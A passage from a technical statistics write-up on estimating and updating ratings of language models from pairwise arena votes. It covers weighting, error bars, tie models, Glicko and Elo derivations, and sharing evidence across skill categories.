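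Arena-Rank can also weight each vote inversely to how often its pair of models appears. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, this would only add noise. If it is wrong, a model's rating depends on which opponents it faced, and weighting evens out the mix. Suppose B and C have equal ratings, and A wins 60% of 900 votes against B but 40% of 100 votes against C. Unweighted, A wins 58% and leads by 56 points. Weighting counts the two opponents equally, which puts A level with them. It also cuts the effective sample from 1,000 votes to 360, which widens the margin of error from 21.5 points to 36. Arena's intervals widened after it improved its weighting in July 2025, and more models tied as a result.

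LMArena prints the package's results for a basic fit to the whole 140k dataset. Three of the top ten models were:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124.1 | 1,117.6 to 1,130.5 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (March) | 1,097.9 | 1,082.0 to 1,113.8 | 65.7 |
| o3 | 1,079.4 | 1,072.9 to 1,085.9 | 11.1 |

The preview leads o3 by 18.5 points. If the two errors are roughly independent, the 95% margin of error on that lead is 1.96 × √(65.7 + 11.1), or 17.2, so the interval for the lead just excludes zero even though the two models' separate intervals overlap. People often read such an overlap as a tie, but that is too cautious for a single pair. Someone comparing every pair in a ranking needs a stricter standard than this 95% margin.

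### Why intervals come out too narrow

In their usual form, all of these formulas treat votes as independent. Suppose 1,000 votes between two models come from 100 prompts, with ten votes on each, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. This increases the variance by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 1,000 votes therefore give as much information as 526 independent votes, and the true margin of error is 30 points instead of 21.5.

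Arena removes many of the most repeated prompts, but repeated voters remain. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of 2.7 each, and some people must have voted far more often. To account for this, one can resample whole voters or whole prompts in the bootstrap, or add up each voter's errors before squaring them in the sandwich formula. Both methods require records of which votes belong together. Raychev and colleagues warned that comparisons sharing a prompt or an answer could be dependent, but their stored results no longer had the labels needed to correct for it.

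Publishing only the best of several scores adds an upward bias that the error bars don't show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could do this on Arena by testing several variants privately, and it counted 27 variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each had 1,000 votes, the luckiest would score about 22 points too high on average. New votes collected after the choice remove the bias. Since September 2025, when Arena has first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the public release.

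Error bars also don't account for mistakes that many voters share. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check answers carefully, two of the students preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b in 89% and 87% of battles, compared with 81% for the original voters. These rates give GPT-4-Turbo a lead of about 370 and 329 Elo points with the students and 254 with the voters. The sample was small, but collecting more votes from the same public would only narrow the interval around the voters' result.

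### What to do with ties

Arena has traditionally counted a tie as half a win for each model, which in the formulas above means setting y to ½. Two older models give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao-Kupper model, voters call a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. The Davidson model adds a term for ties to the Bradley-Terry formula and leaves the odds between a win and a loss unchanged:

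$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{(\theta_A-\theta_B)/2} + e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)/2} + \nu}$$

where ν sets how common ties are. The choice affects the size of the gaps. Suppose A wins 50 votes against B, loses 30 and ties 20:

| Treatment of ties | A's lead in Elo points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each, Laplace | 70 | 70 |
| Half a win each, sandwich | 70 | 62 |
| Ties dropped | 89 | 79 |
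| Rao-Kupper | 74 | 65 |
| Davidson | 89 | 79 |

In the last four rows, the lead is about 1.13 times its margin, so all four give nearly the same evidence that A is better. The Laplace margin in the first row is too wide because it is calculated as if a tie were as noisy as a win or a loss.

Ameli and colleagues tested 30 versions of these models on their 1.37 million votes, 20.4% of which were ties. A single tie parameter fitted poorly, so they let the tendency to tie vary between pairs of AI models through a small number of shared factors. On votes held back from the fit, ten factors cut the Rao-Kupper model's typical error in the number of ties per pair from 67 to 32. With 20 factors the error rose back to 66, although the fit to the training votes improved. The 20-factor version has 2,709 parameters, so it was probably fitting noise. A single category has far fewer votes and can hardly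 support even ten factors.

The rankings changed little. The Kendall correlation between any two of the 30 versions was at least 0.96, so they agreed on the order of at least about 98% of pairs of models. The treatment of ties therefore matters little to someone who only wants an ordering.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether draws are evidence of equal skill. They used about 160,000 votes from Arena's text, search and vision arenas, of which 30% to 40% were draws. Four rating systems predicted each result, including draws, before updating on it. Skipping the updates after draws produced relative gains in accuracy of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online Bradley-Terry method, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gains came specifically from ignoring draws.

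GPT-4.1 then graded 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings barely predicted draws, except that draws were slightly rarer among the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps.

The result about closeness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Davidson model also predicts only a small effect. If 35% of votes between equal models are ties, it predicts 34% at a 100-point gap and 32% at 200 points. The link with easy prompts is stronger evidence, since it suggests many ties happen because both models could answer the question. The accuracy gains support the same conclusion, but they are modest and come from online systems, so a fit to all the votes at once might gain less.

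If ties depend mostly on the prompt, counting them as half-wins distorts comparisons between categories. Suppose that in a second category A still wins five decisive votes for every three that B wins, but half of all votes are ties. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks A's lead from 70 points to 44, while dropping the ties or using the Davidson model gives 89 points in both categories. An operator who plans to carry rating gaps from one category to another should therefore use one of those two methods. Otherwise, ties in easy categories will make the models look more alike than they are.

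## Updating a rating and its uncertainty as votes arrive

Sequential rating systems such as Elo keep only a short summary of past votes and adjust it as new ones arrive. Mark Glickman created Glicko in 1995 to correct Elo's fixed step size. Glicko stores each rating with its standard deviation, called the rating deviation (RD), and uses the RD to set how far the next votes move the rating.

*Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) describes Glicko, a rating system designed with chess federations in mind. With tens of thousands of players whose skills might be changing, a full statistical fit took too much computing to run regularly. Glicko replaces it with a few formulas that give each player's new rating and RD in a single pass, and they apply unchanged to AI models.

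### Deriving the Glicko update

Glicko groups votes into rating periods and treats all the votes in a period as simultaneous. If a model starts a period with rating r and rating deviation RD, its true rating R has a normal prior with mean r and standard deviation RD. During the period, the model faces opponents with ratings r_j and deviations RD_j, and its score s_j is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss.

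The opponents' true ratings are uncertain too, so the chance of winning has to be averaged over their possible values. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise from a logistic distribution to the rating difference and giving the first model the vote if the total is positive. On the θ scale this noise has variance π²/3. Uncertainty about the opponent adds a further q²RD_j², where q = ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576, converts Elo points to θ. The combined noise is still roughly logistic but more spread out, which has the same effect as shrinking the rating difference by the factor

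$$g(RD_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD_j^2/\pi^2}}$$

The model's predicted chance of beating opponent j is therefore

$$E_j = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g(RD_j)(r - r_j)/400}}$$

For an opponent with an RD of 30, g is 0.995, so the correction hardly matters. With an RD of 300, g is 0.724, so a 200-point lead counts as about 145 points.

The log-posterior for R adds the prior to the log-likelihood of the results:

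$$\log p(R \mid \text{results}) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{(R-r)^2}{2RD^2} + \sum_j \left[s_j \log E_j(R) + (1-s_j)\log(1-E_j(R))\right]$$

where E_j(R) is the formula for E_j with R in place of r. Newton's method looks for the peak of such a curve by dividing its slope by its curvature, moving by that amount and repeating. Glicko takes one Newton step from the old rating, as Glickman (2025) explains in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* for a later system of the same kind. At R = r the prior is flat, so the slope is q Σ g(RD_j)(s_j − E_j). The curvature, with its sign reversed, is 1/RD² + 1/d², where

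$$d^2 = \left[q^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)^2 E_j(1-E_j)\right]^{-1}$$

The term 1/d² is the Fisher information from the period's votes. Dividing slope by curvature gives the new rating, and the inverse of the curvature gives the new variance:

$$r' = r + \frac{q}{1/RD^2 + 1/d^2}\sum_j g(RD_j)(s_j - E_j), \qquad RD' = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1/RD^2 + 1/d^2}}$$

Glicko's update is a Laplace approximation with the curvature measured at the old rating instead of at the posterior's peak. Before each period, Glicko raises the rating deviation (RD) to √(RD² + c²t), up to a maximum of 350, to allow for changes in skill over the t periods since the player last competed.

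### Glickman's worked example

In Glickman's example, a player rated 1,500 with an RD of 200 wins one game and loses two. Needham's *Glicko Rating System* (2013) reproduces the example in code and gives the intermediate values of g and E. The last column, calculated from these values, shows how much each game changes the player's rating.

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | Result | g | E | Change |
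|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 30 | Win | 0.995 | 0.639 | +47.4 |
| 1,550 | 100 | Loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −54.3 |
| 1,700 | 300 | Loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −28.9 |

The sum of g²E(1−E) over the three games is 0.562, so d² is 53,686. The new variance is 1/(1/40,000 + 1/53,686), or 22,922, which makes the new RD 151.4. The change in rating is q × 22,922, or 131.9, multiplied by the sum of g(s − E), which is −0.272. The rating therefore falls by 35.9 points to 1,464.1. Its 95% interval still runs from about 1,167 to 1,761.

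In the same games, the 1,400-rated opponent loses only 1.7 points because its RD of 30 means its rating was already well known, while the 1,700-rated opponent gains 84 points. In Elo, if every player has the same K, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses.

One Newton step is accurate here, since repeating it would move the rating by less than a tenth of a point, but it is less accurate when results are one-sided. Suppose a new model enters at 1,500 with an RD of 350 and wins five straight votes against a well-established model rated 1,500. The posterior peaks at 1,872, but Glicko gives 1,790 if it processes the five votes as one period and 1,834 if it processes them one at a time. Both estimates are too low because each vote provides less information as the rating gap grows, while a Newton step assumes that the curvature stays the same.

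### Elo as a filter with a fixed step

For a single vote against an opponent whose rating is well known, g is close to 1 and the Glicko update has the same form as Elo's, with K equal to q × RD'². Unlike Elo's K, Glicko's shrinks as votes accumulate. The table assumes that a model enters with an RD of 350 and meets evenly matched opponents with well-known ratings.

| Votes so far | RD | K for the next vote | Points gained by winning it |
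|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 350 | 175 |
| 2 | 200 | 173 | 86 |
| 11 | 100 | 53 | 27 |
| 47 | 50 | 14 | 7 |
| 301 | 20 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Elo with a constant K of 32 behaves like Glicko with the RD fixed at about 75. Its rating updates are therefore too small for a model with five votes and much too large for one with several hundred. A model with 180 votes, the average in the 140k dataset's general coding category, would have a Glicko K of about 3.8. Chess federations adjust K roughly by hand, usually setting it at 32 for novices and 16 for masters.

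### Glicko-2 and TrueSkill

Glicko assumes that every player's skill drifts at the same rate. Glickman (2001) argued in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* that a fixed variance does not allow for sudden changes. Glicko-2 therefore stores a third number for each player, the volatility σ, which is the typical change in the player's skill over one rating period. New players usually start with σ = 0.06 on the θ scale, or about 10 Elo points.

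After each rating period, Glicko-2 compares the player's results with the range expected from chance and the current RD. Results far outside that range raise the volatility σ, and unsurprising results lower it slightly. The system then adds σ² to the squared RD and applies the Glicko formulas, so a player with erratic results gets larger updates. An AI model whose weights never change has no volatility of its own, so there is much less reason to estimate σ. Software written before February 2012 may lack a correction, announced that month on Glickman's website, *Glicko Ratings*, that made the volatility calculation stable.

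Microsoft developed TrueSkill for online games with teams or more than two players, though arena votes don't need the team features because they always compare two answers. Like Glicko, TrueSkill stores a mean and a standard deviation for each player, but it assumes normal noise instead of logistic noise. For a win between two players, it calculates the mean and variance of each player's posterior exactly, whereas Glicko approximates them with a Newton step. TrueSkill also gives draws their own probability by treating a draw as two performances within a set margin of each other.

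Glicko and Glicko-2 count a tie as half a win, which can fail when ties are very common. In correspondence chess, about 95% of games between top players end in draws, and the federation's Elo ratings had stagnated because draws barely moved them. Glickman designed a replacement in which the chance of a draw rises with the average strength of the two players, and the federation adopted it in 2023. Arenas could develop the same problem if models become so good that voters usually can't choose between their answers.

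### The covariances that Glicko discards

A full fit to 30 models produces 30 variances and 435 covariances between pairs of ratings. Glicko keeps only the variances. To show what is lost, the computer scientist Rémi Coulom gives the example of two players who enter at the same time and play many games, but only against each other. Their results measure the gap between them but provide very little information about how either compares with the other players.

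Suppose A and B both enter at 1,500 with an RD of 350 and split 100 votes evenly. A then wins 15 of 20 votes against C, an established model rated 1,500. Since A and B are about equally good, A's votes against C are also evidence about B. The full fit below uses the same starting distributions as Glicko, which treats each group of votes as one period.

| | Full fit | Glicko |
|---|---|---|
| RD of A and of B after their 100 votes | 248 | 51 |
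| Standard deviation of the gap between them | 35 | 73 |
| A's rating after the votes against C | 1,669 | 1,553 |
| B's rating after the votes against C | 1,668 | 1,500 |

Glicko's RD of 51 is far too small because its formulas treat the error in the opponent's rating as independent across votes, as if it averaged out over 100 votes. The error is the same in every vote. Glicko also leaves B at 1,500 when A beats C, so the published ratings show A 53 points ahead of B, although A won half of the votes between them.

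Glickman (2025) says that relying on opponents' old ratings is justified when those ratings are well informed and the opponents play few games during the period. A new model that joins an established arena and meets many different opponents comes close to meeting these conditions. A newly opened category is further from meeting them, because every model is new. Suppose 30 evenly matched models entered with an RD of 350 and received six votes per pair. If Glicko processed all the votes as one period, its 95% margin for a rating gap would be 108 points, compared with 72 for the full fit. Updating after each vote would reduce Glicko's margin to about 74, because the opponents' RDs would shrink along the way.

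### Tests on votes between language models

Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, which carries no information if the models stay the same. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by simulating 1,000 votes between two models and reshuffling them up to 10,000 times. Both models started at 1,400, and K ranged from 1 to 64. Ratings were stable if the better model won at least 60% of votes. When it won close to 50%, a single run could easily put the wrong model ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging over 100 or more orders made the ratings much steadier.

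In Elo, K sets how far each vote moves the ratings. With K at 32, the rating gap between two models that meet only each other keeps varying around its true value with a standard deviation of about 76 points, no matter how many votes they receive. A 55% win rate corresponds to a 35-point lead, so a model with that win rate would be rated below its opponent at the end of about a third of runs. Lowering K to 1 reduces the standard deviation to 13 points, but the gap then takes about 240 votes to move halfway to its true value.

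This slow movement caused errors in a simulation with three models, where A won 75% of votes against B, and B won 51% against C. With K at 1, C's rating was 19 points above B's even after averaging over 100 vote orders. A's average lead over B was 153 points, but a 75% win rate implies 191, so the ratings were still moving when the votes ran out. With K at 16, the averaged ratings ranked the models correctly.

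Boubdir and colleagues then used real Arena votes, leaving out ties and choosing pairs of models with at least 300 votes. Claude-1 won 59% of its votes against Claude-2.1, and their ratings were consistent across settings. GPT-4-0314 won 51% against GPT-4-0613, and their ratings were volatile when calculated from one order of the votes but steadier when averaged over at least 100 orders. The paper recommends this averaging, with a smaller K for closely matched models.

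This advice removes the noise from vote order but not the noise in the votes themselves. In the simulation with three models, averaging over 100 orders with K at 1 gave standard errors of about half a point. But if one model's true win rate against another is 51%, the weaker model will still win more of their 1,000 votes about a quarter of the time, and reshuffling can't correct that. The small standard errors could mislead a reader into thinking the ranking is settled.

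Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared four rating systems on two datasets. The first had 244,978 Arena votes between 57 models, spread unevenly, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. The second was balanced, with 2,858 votes on 11 models. For each dataset, they fitted the ratings to 75% of the votes and predicted how many of the remaining votes each model would win. Their F1 score measures the overlap between predicted and actual wins, with 1 as a perfect score. For every three models where most voters preferred A to B and B to C, they also checked whether the final ranking kept that order.

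| System | F1, Arena | F1, balanced data | Orders kept, Arena | Orders kept, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 68% | 53% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 57% | 53% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 77% | 57% |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 | 51% | 52% |

The Markov chain method ranks models by simulating walkers that move between them, usually to the winner of a vote. Daynauth and colleagues recommended Glicko for large, uneven datasets, arguing that its rating deviation (RD) prevents models with few votes from ranking too high. Glicko's accuracy also changed less than Elo's when they varied the settings. But Elo predicted wins better on the Arena votes, and Bradley-Terry preserved more of the voters' orderings.

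The argument from RD is also weak for these data. Even the model with the fewest votes had 954, enough to reduce its RD to about 11. A starting RD of 350 would then pull its rating only about 0.1% of the way back to the starting value. For models with few votes, a Bradley-Terry fit with a prior gives the same protection.

Daynauth and colleagues attributed Bradley-Terry's lower F1 to overestimating strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. That explanation is surprising because a maximum-likelihood fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins on the votes used for fitting. The low score may instead come from how the test handles ties or averages over pairs of models. F1 also compares win totals, so it doesn't directly test the predicted probability for each vote.

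In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Elo with a single fit to all the votes. They started with 33,000 Arena conversations from April to June 2023 and kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 4,321 votes by 42 people on 20 models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher predicted probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. Guessing scores 0.5. Elo averaged over 1,000 shuffles of the votes scored 0.749, and the single fit scored 0.750. Averaging Elo over many vote orders therefore seems to give roughly the same result as the single fit, but more slowly.

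Liu and colleagues also gave each voter an ability parameter, which multiplies the rating difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. It is high for voters whose votes closely follow the ratings and negative for those who tend to vote against them. Adding the parameter raised the AUC slightly, to 0.758. An operator can estimate it only for frequent voters, who were rare among the 13,000 internet addresses in the original data.

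### When to refit and when to update

If the models are fixed, refitting all the votes is the better default. The result doesn't depend on the order of the votes, and the fit provides the covariances needed to calculate the margin on any rating gap. Refitting also lets an operator correct old data. Arena has introduced new filters for suspicious votes, and an operator may want to relabel old prompts with a better classifier. With a batch fit, the operator can change the data and run the fit again, but a sequential system has no simple way to remove the effect of bad votes from its ratings.

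An arena with a few hundred models hardly needs sequential updating for its speed, which was the original argument for it. Clayton's changes to the Arena code had already cut its calculation to 8 seconds. Sequential updating is still useful if the operator needs a new rating immediately after each vote, for example to choose which two models to compare next. It also suits a company that may not keep its users' votes, or a setting in which the competitors' skills actually change.

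An arena can also update after each vote without discarding the covariances. Let θ̂ be the current ratings on the θ scale and Σ their covariance matrix. For a vote between two models, let x be 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, let s be the result, and let p be the first model's predicted chance of winning. One Newton step then gives

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta + \frac{\Sigma x\,(s-p)}{1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top\Sigma x}, \qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - \frac{p(1-p)\,\Sigma x\,x^\top\Sigma}{1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top\Sigma x}$$

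The vector Σx contains the covariance of each model's rating with the gap between the two models in the vote. A vote therefore also changes the rating of a model that wasn't in it, if that rating is correlated with the gap. In the example with A, B and C, applying A's 20 votes against C in one step moves A to 1,658 and B to 1,657, close to the full fit's 1,669 and 1,668. An operator could run the full fit each night and use this rule during the day, starting from the night's ratings and covariances.

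The matrix is small enough to store even with a separate rating for each category. Thirty models in ten categories have 300 ratings, which need 45,150 variances and covariances. A coding vote changes only coding ratings if the covariances between categories are zero, but under the same formula it can also change a model's mathematics rating if they are positive.

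## Linking categories through correlated skill

If models that are good at coding also tend to be good at mathematics, a win on a coding prompt is weak evidence of mathematical skill. Partial pooling can use that evidence by giving each model one rating per category, with a prior under which the ratings tend to rise and fall together. Each vote then changes all of a model's ratings. But unless the two skills are perfectly correlated, coding votes alone can't fully determine a mathematics rating, however many there are, and they can reduce its uncertainty by less than one might expect.

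### Updating every category from one vote

Let R be the list of every model's rating in every category, in Elo points. Before a vote, R has a normal distribution with mean r and covariance matrix S. With two categories, each new model contributes this block to S:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tau_c^2 & \rho\,\tau_c\tau_m \\ \rho\,\tau_c\tau_m & \tau_m^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here τ_c and τ_m are the standard deviations of ratings across models in coding and mathematics, and ρ is the skill correlation. Each category still needs its own zero point. If the average model is rated 1,500 in both, ρ measures whether models that are above average at coding tend to be above average at mathematics.

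A coding vote depends only on the gap between two coding ratings. The contrast vector a picks out that gap. It has 1 for the winner's coding rating, −1 for the loser's, and 0 everywhere else, including every mathematics rating. After the vote, the log-posterior is

$$\log p(R \mid \text{win}) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(R-r)^\top S^{-1}(R-r) + \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,a^\top R}}$$

where b is ln(10)/400, the constant that appeared as q in the Glicko formulas. If p is the winner's predicted chance of winning, the slope at r is b(1−p)a. The curvature there, with its sign reversed, is S⁻¹ + b²p(1−p)aaᵀ. Ingram (2021), in *How to extend Elo*, takes a single Newton step from r, as Glicko does. A standard identity, the Sherman-Morrison formula, then removes the need to invert a matrix:

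$$r' = r + \frac{b(1-p)\,Sa}{1+b^2p(1-p)\,a^\top Sa}, \qquad S' = S - \frac{b^2p(1-p)\,Sa\,a^\top S}{1+b^2p(1-p)\,a^\top Sa}$$

This update applies the one-category rule from the discussion of sequential updates to a longer list of ratings, so a coding vote can move mathematics ratings too. Suppose two new models start at 1,500 in both categories, with a spread of 150 points and a correlation of 0.8 between the categories. The winner of a coding vote gains 47 points in coding and 38 in mathematics, and the loser loses the same amounts.

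Updating r but keeping S fixed gives a correlated version of Elo, in which the steps never shrink, while carrying S′ forward to the next vote gives a correlated version of Glicko. Ingram justifies the fixed version by comparing it to a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity from noisy measurements. If a player's skill drifts and the player competes regularly, the uncertainty settles at a level where each match adds as much information as the drift removes. *Simplified Kalman filter for on-line rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2023) derives Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill as versions of one approximate Kalman filter.

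### How many mathematics votes a coding vote is worth

Suppose a new model with the same prior wins 60 of 100 coding votes against an opponent known to be rated 1,500. The results below come from applying the formulas above to all 100 votes in one step.

The votes alone would give the coding rating a variance of 1,207. Combining this with the prior variance of 22,500 gives a variance of 1,146, or a standard deviation of 34 points. The model won 10 more votes than expected, which raises its coding rating by b × 1,146 × 10, or 66 points, to 1,566. Its mathematics rating rises by 0.8 times as much, to 1,553, but the standard deviation there falls only from 150 to 94.

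To see why it falls so little, write C for the model's true coding rating and M for its true mathematics rating. The prior is equivalent to

$$M - 1500 = \rho\,(C - 1500) + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the part of mathematical skill that coding skill doesn't predict. It has a standard deviation of 150√(1−ρ²) and is independent of C. Coding votes provide information about C and none about ε. Even if they determined C exactly, the standard deviation of M would still be 150 × √(1−0.8²), or 90 points. The first 100 coding votes have already brought it down to 94.

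This floor can be converted into direct votes. Suppose both categories have spread τ and the opponents are evenly matched with the model and have known ratings. Then n mathematics votes reduce the variance to 1/(1/τ² + b²n/4). Setting this equal to the floor, τ²(1−ρ²), and solving for n gives the most that coding votes can ever be worth:

$$n_{\max} = \frac{4}{b^2\tau^2}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2} \approx \left(\frac{347}{\tau}\right)^2\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

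With τ at 150 and ρ at 0.8, the answer is about 10 votes. The same calculation for a finite number m of coding votes gives

$$n = \frac{n_0\,\rho^2 m}{n_0 + (1-\rho^2)\,m}, \qquad n_0 = \left(\frac{347}{\tau}\right)^2$$

so the earliest coding votes are each worth almost ρ² of a mathematics vote, and later ones are worth less and less. The table gives the equivalent number of mathematics votes for a spread of 150 points.

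| Skill correlation | 10 coding votes | 100 coding votes | 1,000 coding votes | Unlimited coding votes | Lowest possible SD in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 130 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 32 | 47 | 50 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 71 | 208 | 264 | 21 |

The ceiling depends on the spread of ratings as well as the correlation. If models' ratings had a standard deviation of only 50 points, unlimited coding votes at a correlation of 0.8 would be as informative as 86 mathematics votes, because telling such similar models apart takes many more direct votes. If the opponent is also new and its rating is equally uncertain, the gap between the two models has twice the prior variance, so the ceiling, measured in votes between them, halves.

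*Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019) compared a related bound with real data, combining live online experiments with simulator runs. The squared correlation between simulator and reality was 0.8 for one outcome and 0.09 for another. From 19 live observations alone, predictions were more uncertain for the first outcome than for the second. Adding simulator data reversed the order, as the bound predicted.

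Borrowing from several categories raises the limit on how much other categories' votes can help, but not by much. Ashton and Sollich (2012) showed in *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression* that when many related functions are learned at once and all pairs of tasks have correlation ρ, data from the other tasks reduce the error variance to a plateau of 1−ρ times its starting value. It falls further only when the task gets considerable data of its own. For a spread of 150 points and a correlation of 0.8, that plateau is a standard deviation of 67 points. With nine other categories, each with unlimited votes, the lowest possible standard deviation would be 71 points, equivalent to about 19 direct votes.

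Ashton and Sollich also found that data from other tasks can become almost useless once the task of interest has plenty of data. The same happens with ratings, so new models gain most from linked categories. At a correlation of 0.8, unlimited coding votes reduce the standard deviation of a model's mathematics rating from 89 to 70 points if the model has 10 mathematics votes, but only from 25.5 to 24.9 if it has 180.

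These formulas also apply to the earlier partial pooling example, in which X won 28 of 44 technical coding votes against Y but only three of six in general coding. With a spread of 150 points for each model in each category, X's estimated lead in general coding is 17 points at a correlation of 0.5, 39 at 0.8 and 65 at 0.95. At 0.8, the lead's 95% margin is 191 points, so the general and technical coding votes together still don't establish which model is better at general coding.

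The correlated version of Glicko handles these unequal amounts of evidence better than the correlated version of Elo. Suppose the model from the worked example, after its 100 coding votes, wins a mathematics vote against a 1,500-rated opponent. If S has been updated, the win adds 20 points in mathematics but only 2 in coding, because the 100 votes have already made the coding rating fairly certain. If S had kept its original shape, the coding rating would move 80% as far as the mathematics rating, so a few mathematics votes could disturb a coding rating based on hundreds of votes.

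### Learning the covariances from votes

An operator doesn't know S in advance. One way to choose it is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded votes after averaging over all the ratings that S allows. The Laplace approximation makes this practical:

$$\log p(\text{votes} \mid S) \approx \ell(\hat R) + \log N(\hat R \mid r, S) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|A| + \text{constant}$$

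Here R̂ is the peak of the posterior, ℓ is the log-likelihood, N is the normal prior density and A is the curvature at the peak. The first term is higher when the ratings fit the votes better. The other two penalise a prior that puts much of its probability on ratings the votes rule out. If models have similar relative strengths in coding and mathematics, a high correlation makes the votes more probable because the prior puts less probability on models being good at only one of them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses this approximation to choose prior scales for a Bradley-Terry model in which language models answer questions written by other models.

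A sequential system can calculate nearly the same quantity as it runs. It predicts each vote just before seeing the result and sums the log probabilities it gave to the actual results. It then repeats the run with different values of S. For each prediction, Ingram divides the expected rating gap by √(1 + πb²σ²/8), where σ is the standard deviation of the gap, and then applies the logistic formula. The correction makes uncertain predictions less extreme, much like Glicko's factor g.

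Ten categories have ten spreads and 45 correlations, which is a lot to learn from perhaps 30 models. The simplest alternative assumes that a model's rating in each category is the category average plus a general skill, shared by all categories, plus a deviation specific to that category. If general skill has variance σ_g² and the deviations have variance σ_d², then every pair of categories has correlation

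$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_d^2}$$

In the worked example, σ_g is 134 points and σ_d is 67. Using only these two parameters replaces 55 unknowns, but it assumes that coding is as closely related to poetry as to mathematics. A more flexible version uses S = LLᵀ + diag(v), where each column of L is a shared factor with a different strength in each category, and v holds the variances of the deviations. With one factor and ten categories, it has 20 parameters.

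Studies of benchmarks that mark answers against a key suggest that general skill accounts for much of the variation between language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor explained 65.6%. If every benchmark depended equally on that factor, these shares would imply correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 between benchmarks.

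Other results leave room for specialisation. The research group Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large component and a borderline second one, which it associated with strength in agentic tasks but weakness in vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability score predicted benchmark results well, although some models did better in particular areas than expected from their score. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used eight factors. This may still be consistent with one large general factor, because the paper's method rotates the factors towards separate groups of tasks, which can divide a general factor among them.

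A low-rank model, such as the one Li and colleagues use for arena votes, keeps the shared factors and drops the category-specific deviations. It can estimate ratings from very few votes, but it removes the floor on uncertainty. With a single factor, the correlation between any two categories is 1 or −1, so enough coding votes would determine a mathematics rating exactly. With more factors, the same happens once votes in other categories have determined all of a model's factors. An operator who isn't sure that the factors capture everything should therefore keep diag(v).

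Correlations are hard to estimate however S is structured. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of (1−ρ²)/√(N(1+ρ²)) on the standard error of a correlation estimated from N paired observations. Even if an operator knew the exact ratings of 30 models in both categories, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.8 would have a standard error of at least 0.05, giving a 95% range of about 0.7 to 0.9. Over that range, with a 150-point spread in ratings, unlimited coding votes would tell an operator as much about a model's mathematics rating as anywhere from 5 to 23 mathematics votes. Real ratings are uncertain, which widens the range further.

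Hvarfner and colleagues also tested the marginal likelihood on very small samples. They generated two source tasks, each with a true correlation of 0.8 with a target task, and used five observations of the target and four of each source. In one run, the estimated correlations were +1.00 and −0.95. Wrong signs and extreme values were common over 25 runs. In a wider set of tests, the standard multi-task method did worse than ignoring the sources on most of the functions tested.

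Their three remedies apply fairly directly to arenas. The first is to estimate each category's average and spread together with the correlations, instead of treating the average and spread as known and rescaling the ratings beforehand. The second is to rule out negative correlations, which are seldom plausible between broad skills and can easily arise from noise. The third is to observe the source and target at the same points, which for an arena means collecting votes on the same models in both categories. Even large coding and mathematics leaderboards provide little information about ρ if they share few models.

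### When the assumed correlation is wrong

An error in ρ distorts the error bars more than the ratings. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the spread is 150 points, and coding votes have determined every model's coding rating exactly. The operator has no mathematics votes and predicts mathematics ratings using an assumed correlation. The third column gives the root-mean-square error of those predictions.

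| Assumed correlation | Stated SD | Actual error | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 120 | 95 | 99% |
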